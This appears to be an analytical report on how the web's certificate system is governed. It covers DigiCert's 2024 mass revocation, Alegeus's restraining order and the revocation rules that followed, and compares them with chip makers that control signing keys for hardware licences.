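Mozilla, Google and several hundred security researchers opposed the draft in 2023. They feared it would make browsers trust whichever issuers a government chose and stop browser makers from holding those issuers to stricter security rules. A government that controlled an issuer could get a certificate in the name of, say, an email provider, place its own computer between the provider and a user, and read the user's messages without the browser showing a warning.

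Official approval does not guarantee that an issuer will keep browser makers' trust. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer whose customers included the country's government. They made a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of learning about the certificate, and it was bankrupt within a month.

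The final text partly addresses the objection. Its preamble says that the duty to recognise qualified certificates doesn't affect browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic with the technology they think best. A browser could perhaps show a company's name from a qualified certificate while applying its own rules to the certificate that encrypts the connection. The exception in Article 45a would also cover a break-in like DigiNotar's.

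The exception would less clearly cover an issuer like Entrust, whose record consisted mainly of broken rules, late reports and unkept promises. A browser maker might have to wait for something worse to happen. National supervisors may not be neutral either. Taiwan's digital ministry relied on Chunghwa for its own websites, and one of its officials quickly said the certificates were secure. A European supervisor whose government used the issuer in question would be under similar pressure. The EU is right to want an outside review, but the review would be more convincing if the reviewer came from outside the issuer's country.

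### Chip makers that hold signing keys

Browsers and chips both rely on checking signatures. On the web, one company usually keeps the list of trusted signers and a different company signs. With ordinary firmware, the chip maker does both, so it can both change the rules and decide who may apply them.

The largest difference for the people affected is that website owners can switch certificate issuers, but chip owners can't switch firmware signers. If Chrome stops trusting an issuer, a website owner can get a certificate from another one, sometimes within minutes and for free, and keep the same computers, software and web address. If a chip owner loses confidence in the company that signs its firmware, or that company refuses to sign, the owner's only alternative is to buy different chips, because no other company's signature will work on the existing ones.

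Website owners can't choose their visitors' browsers, so they depend on Google's judgement about certificate issuers almost as much as a chip owner depends on the chip maker. But at worst, Google's decision on Entrust made most of them change supplier. Their lack of a formal appeal is therefore fairly tolerable, but it is a poor reason to deny one to a data centre whose machines might stop.

Chrome also lets a company restore a rejected issuer to the trusted list on its own computers. The owner of a flexHEG chip whose rules governments control could not make such an exception, so they would need someone else to appeal to when the signers made a mistake.

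Operating licences could be made more like certificates by letting several bodies issue them. Suppose a chip accepts a licence from any of seven governments, and the group decides to exclude one for selling licences to smugglers. The group could follow Google's treatment of Entrust by announcing a cut-off date four months ahead and honouring licences the excluded government had signed before then. A Norwegian data centre with 90-day licences could renew on the last permitted day, which would give it almost seven months from the announcement to find another issuer. If the excluded government had also leaked its signing key, the others would have to block its licences immediately, and the data centre would need a replacement the same day.

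## The 2024 DigiCert revocation and a customer's court order against it

In July 2024 the certificate issuer DigiCert told 6,807 customers that it would revoke 83,267 of their certificates within a day because of its own mistake. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, persuaded a federal court in Utah to stop DigiCert from revoking the certificates for 72 websites. The court issued the order 40 minutes before DigiCert's announced cut-off.

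### The missing underscore

A customer can prove that it controls example.com by adding an entry to the domain's public records under a random name that DigiCert chooses, such as _x7k2.example.com. Some companies let the public create names under a shared domain, but they can block any name that starts with an underscore. Without the underscore, a stranger who created x7k2.example.com could have obtained a certificate for all of example.com.

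One part of DigiCert's system had left out the underscore since 2019. Engineers restored it by accident in June 2024 while simplifying the code, and a researcher began asking about it on 3 July. Rowley, the head of compliance, who resigned over the affair, writes in the incident report *DigiCert* that the company found the flaw only in a code review on 27 July. The count of 83,267 certificates is probably too high, because DigiCert's records did not show which checks had included an underscore, so it revoked every certificate that might have the fault.

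DigiCert first told the public that the danger was a random value matching a real address by chance, which is almost impossible. A participant on Bugzilla replied that the real danger was a stranger creating a matching address on purpose. The founder of an internet-address company that DigiCert owns then looked for services that would have allowed this. He identified one and found no false certificates there. This finding is reassuring, but it comes from within DigiCert's group, and nobody knew it while the deadline was running.

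### 24 hours or five days

According to DigiCert's *Certificate Management* (2025), issuers must revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the situation. The 24-hour limit applies when an issuer has evidence that its check of who controls an address is unreliable. That limit applied to all 15 listed faults until the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) gave issuers longer where there was no immediate threat.

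Neither deadline has an exception for hardship. The usual justification is that revocation protects a website's visitors, whose risk is the same however inconvenient it is for the website's owner to replace the certificate. On the first day, an issuer may also be unable to tell which certificates went to impostors. Mozilla's guidance at the time did not let issuers excuse a delay by saying they saw no security risk.

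The deadline applies to the issuer, and customers get whatever time is left when the issuer contacts them. DigiCert published a preliminary report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but took another 20 hours to list the affected certificates and start telling customers, partly because the team with access to the data was not readily available. It counted its 24 hours from when it had the list. Critics thought the 24 hours should start when an issuer learns of the problem. If they were right, the deadline was 02:17 on 30 July, and customers had less than four hours' notice.

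Many customers did not get even the notice DigiCert intended. Some thought its email was a scam, and others said they never received it and learned the news from Reddit. Some resellers had not passed on the warning.

DigiCert said that customers running critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare could not replace their certificates in time without serious interruptions. It did not publish the details, although people on Bugzilla repeatedly asked for them, so outsiders can't judge how many of these services would have failed.

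### The order from the Utah court

Most of the times below come from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a second incident report about the missed deadline. The announced cut-off comes from Slashdot's *DigiCert Revoking Certs With Less Than 24 Hours Notice*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the flaw publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert has its list and starts to notify customers |
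| 30 July, 02:10 to 12:56 | DigiCert discusses the effects with browser makers and customers |
| 30 July, 18:50 | The court grants Alegeus's order |
| 30 July, 19:01 | DigiCert receives the order |
| 30 July, 19:30 | Announced cut-off for all the certificates |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to delay every revocation, until 3 August at the latest |
| 2 August | DigiCert and Alegeus jointly ask the court to lift the order |
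| 3 August | The court agrees; DigiCert finishes revoking at 20:47 |

The timeline also lists 11:33 UTC, or 5:33 a.m. in Utah, as the time DigiCert learned of Alegeus's request. DigiCert's lawyers say the court ruled about an hour after the request, so 11:33 is probably local time.

Alegeus runs a payment platform that health insurers and benefits administrators use to manage employees' health accounts. It emailed DigiCert about three hours after the notice, and DigiCert answered about three hours after that. The next morning Alegeus sued for breach of contract and asked for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until a court can hold a proper hearing. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a meeting in Tokyo, sorts Alegeus's arguments under the four things an applicant for such an order must show.

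- Irreparable harm: people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.
- Likely success in the lawsuit: DigiCert had promised valid certificates and had supplied badly checked ones.
- The balance of hardship: a delay would cost DigiCert nothing, and the problem was DigiCert's fault.
- The public interest: millions of consumers would suffer, while seven days' delay would do little harm.

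Alegeus also said that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' warning. It wrongly called DigiCert's 21-hour demand "self-imposed"; browser makers require issuers to meet the deadline.

The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's website certificates for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first. The court had heard only from Alegeus, as the law allows in an emergency, and had seen only part of the contract. The main agreement called itself the entire agreement and had no relevant mention of revocation, according to the blog post *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). DigiCert says this agreement incorporated separate terms of use, which let it revoke a certificate without notice when industry standards require it. A judge who had read those terms might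 have doubted that Alegeus would win, though the risk to healthcare accounts could still have justified a short delay.

### Five days for everyone

The order covered only 72 of the 83,267 certificates DigiCert was due to revoke, but 51 minutes after receiving it, DigiCert postponed all the revocations. The order was probably not the only cause, since DigiCert had been discussing a delay with browser makers for hours. Until then, it had turned down every request for a delay. When it accepted that some customers had exceptional circumstances, it received about 500 requests, could not sort the serious ones from the rest, and gave everybody the same extension.

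Google told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions to rules the whole forum had agreed on. It left the decision to DigiCert, asked for a public report on any delay, and said that this delay alone would not lead to a penalty. It also agreed that customers faced real difficulties that had major implications for critical infrastructure. DigiCert still had reason to worry, because Google had announced its decision against Entrust only a month earlier, and late revocations were part of Entrust's record.

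DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and the two then asked the court to lift the order. DigiCert's lawyers say in one place that it had already revoked the old certificates by then, and in another that it did so only after the court agreed. There was never a hearing, so no court decided whether DigiCert had broken its contract or whether a customer can delay a revocation that browser makers require.

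### Whether customers should get a hearing

A fixed deadline protects small customers as well as website visitors. If an issuer could grant extensions, it would have an obvious reason to find the difficulties of a bank that pays it $500,000 a year more exceptional than those of a shop that pays $100. DigiCert's experience also suggests that hardship is nearly impossible to judge in a day. The company later gave little weight to customers' stated reasons, because they had written them in a hurry and badly wanted an extension.

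Alegeus did not cause the flaw, but it was partly responsible for being unable to react. A certificate may need replacing within hours for many reasons, such as a stolen key, yet Alegeus had promised its clients a notice period that it could not guarantee. The blog post about the lawsuit makes this criticism at length, and it seems fair. It applies less to the clients' employees, who had no say in these contracts and could have lost access to their health accounts.

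A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* made the best argument for a hearing. The reader argued that Alegeus had confirmed by suing that the 72 certificates were its own, so delaying their revocation by a few days carried very little risk. An impostor could say the same thing, so DigiCert would have had to repeat the check with the underscore in place. But software can quickly answer the factual question of who owns the certificates, unlike the question of whose hardship is worst.

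Ryan Dickson of Google's root programme suggested that issuers check control of an address in three ways before issuing a certificate. If one method later turned out to be faulty, the other two might be enough to avoid revocation. DigiCert liked the idea. It would spare customers like Alegeus from replacing their certificates without anyone having to hear their case, but it would not help with faults in the certificate itself.

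### The rules in 2026

Browser makers and issuers responded mainly by preparing for the next mass revocation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed in July 2025 with 29 issuers in favour, none against and one (Entrust) abstaining. Since 1 December 2025 every issuer has had to declare that it has a mass-revocation plan. The plan must set out what triggers it, who does what and how the issuer will contact customers. The issuer must test the plan every year.

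Mozilla grants no exceptions to the deadlines. Since September 2025, its policy has also required issuers to warn customers against using public certificates on systems that can't tolerate quick revocation, and to include a duty to cooperate in their contracts. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced the current version of the policy, which took effect on 1 July and aligns its planning rules with the forum's.

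An issuer that misses a deadline must explain publicly what extensive harm to third parties it was avoiding and why the situation was exceptionally rare and unavoidable. Its auditor must list the delay. Mozilla may remove an issuer that repeatedly delays "without sufficient justification". A good reason can therefore help, but only after the delay and only in the issuer's defence.

In *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation*, Mozilla's Ben Wilson (2024) had raised the idea of allowing delay only when a customer explicitly asked for it and supplied the necessary information, but the final policy gives customers no procedure of their own. It does let issuers "or others" appeal decisions by Mozilla's certificate teams to a senior Firefox committee. Such an appeal would probably not have helped Alegeus, because DigiCert made the decision to revoke and the policy sets no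 deadline for the committee to answer.

Mozilla also considered making issuers revoke a sample of working certificates as a test. In *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of the draft, one issuer objected that its contracts did not allow it to revoke customers' certificates just for practice. Let's Encrypt (2026) describes a less disruptive drill, in which it revokes certificates only on a test system but sends real customers' software the same early-renewal signal it would send in an emergency. DigiCert has added the same kind of signal, but only for customers who use one particular automated system. It has also set a six-hour target for listing affected certificates. On the critics' way of counting, meeting that target would have given customers 18 hours' notice in 2024 instead of less than four.

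Delays have continued despite planning. The Chinese issuer SHECA postponed a revocation due on 13 October 2025 by eight days, according to *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025). Microsoft PKI Services missed a five-day deadline, which surprised Google, which had understood that only about 10% of the domains involved relied on manual work.

New contract terms would make it harder for a customer to argue that an issuer had promised not to revoke, but they can't stop customers from going to court. Sectigo's Tim Callan proposed that DigiCert ban any customer who did, and DigiCert refused to punish people for using their legal rights.

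### Reaching a judge before a chip stops

Alegeus got its order 20 hours and 14 minutes after DigiCert started notifying customers. If DigiCert had given 12 hours' notice, it would have revoked the certificates at 4:36 a.m. Utah time, before the court opened. It also helped that the notice went out on a Monday afternoon, because on a Friday most of the 21-hour notice period would have fallen at night or on a Saturday.

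A chip owner would need at least as long. If a chip maker told a data centre in Texas on Monday evening that its operating licences would end at noon on Tuesday, the owner's lawyers would have one morning to explain to a judge what an operating licence is and why losing it would do lasting harm. With three working days, they could do this properly and the chip maker could respond.

The court must also have power over someone who can stop the change. It may not have that power if a chip needs a new licence signed by a foreign government. Even in Alegeus's case, the order bound only DigiCert. Google could still have blocked the 72 certificates in Chrome, as it later did with eMudhra's weak keys. An order requiring a cloud provider to keep serving a customer would be little use if the chip maker could disable the chips.

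A successful lawsuit can also lead rule-makers to give less notice next time. One participant in Rowley's thread warned that browser makers might cut the deadline to "near-instant" so that nobody could get a court order first. Another said that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone. A chip regulator that had lost a similar case could easily decide to shorten or skip notice too. It would have less reason to do so if owners could get a quick decision from an independent reviewer within the notice period, since fewer of them would need to go to court.
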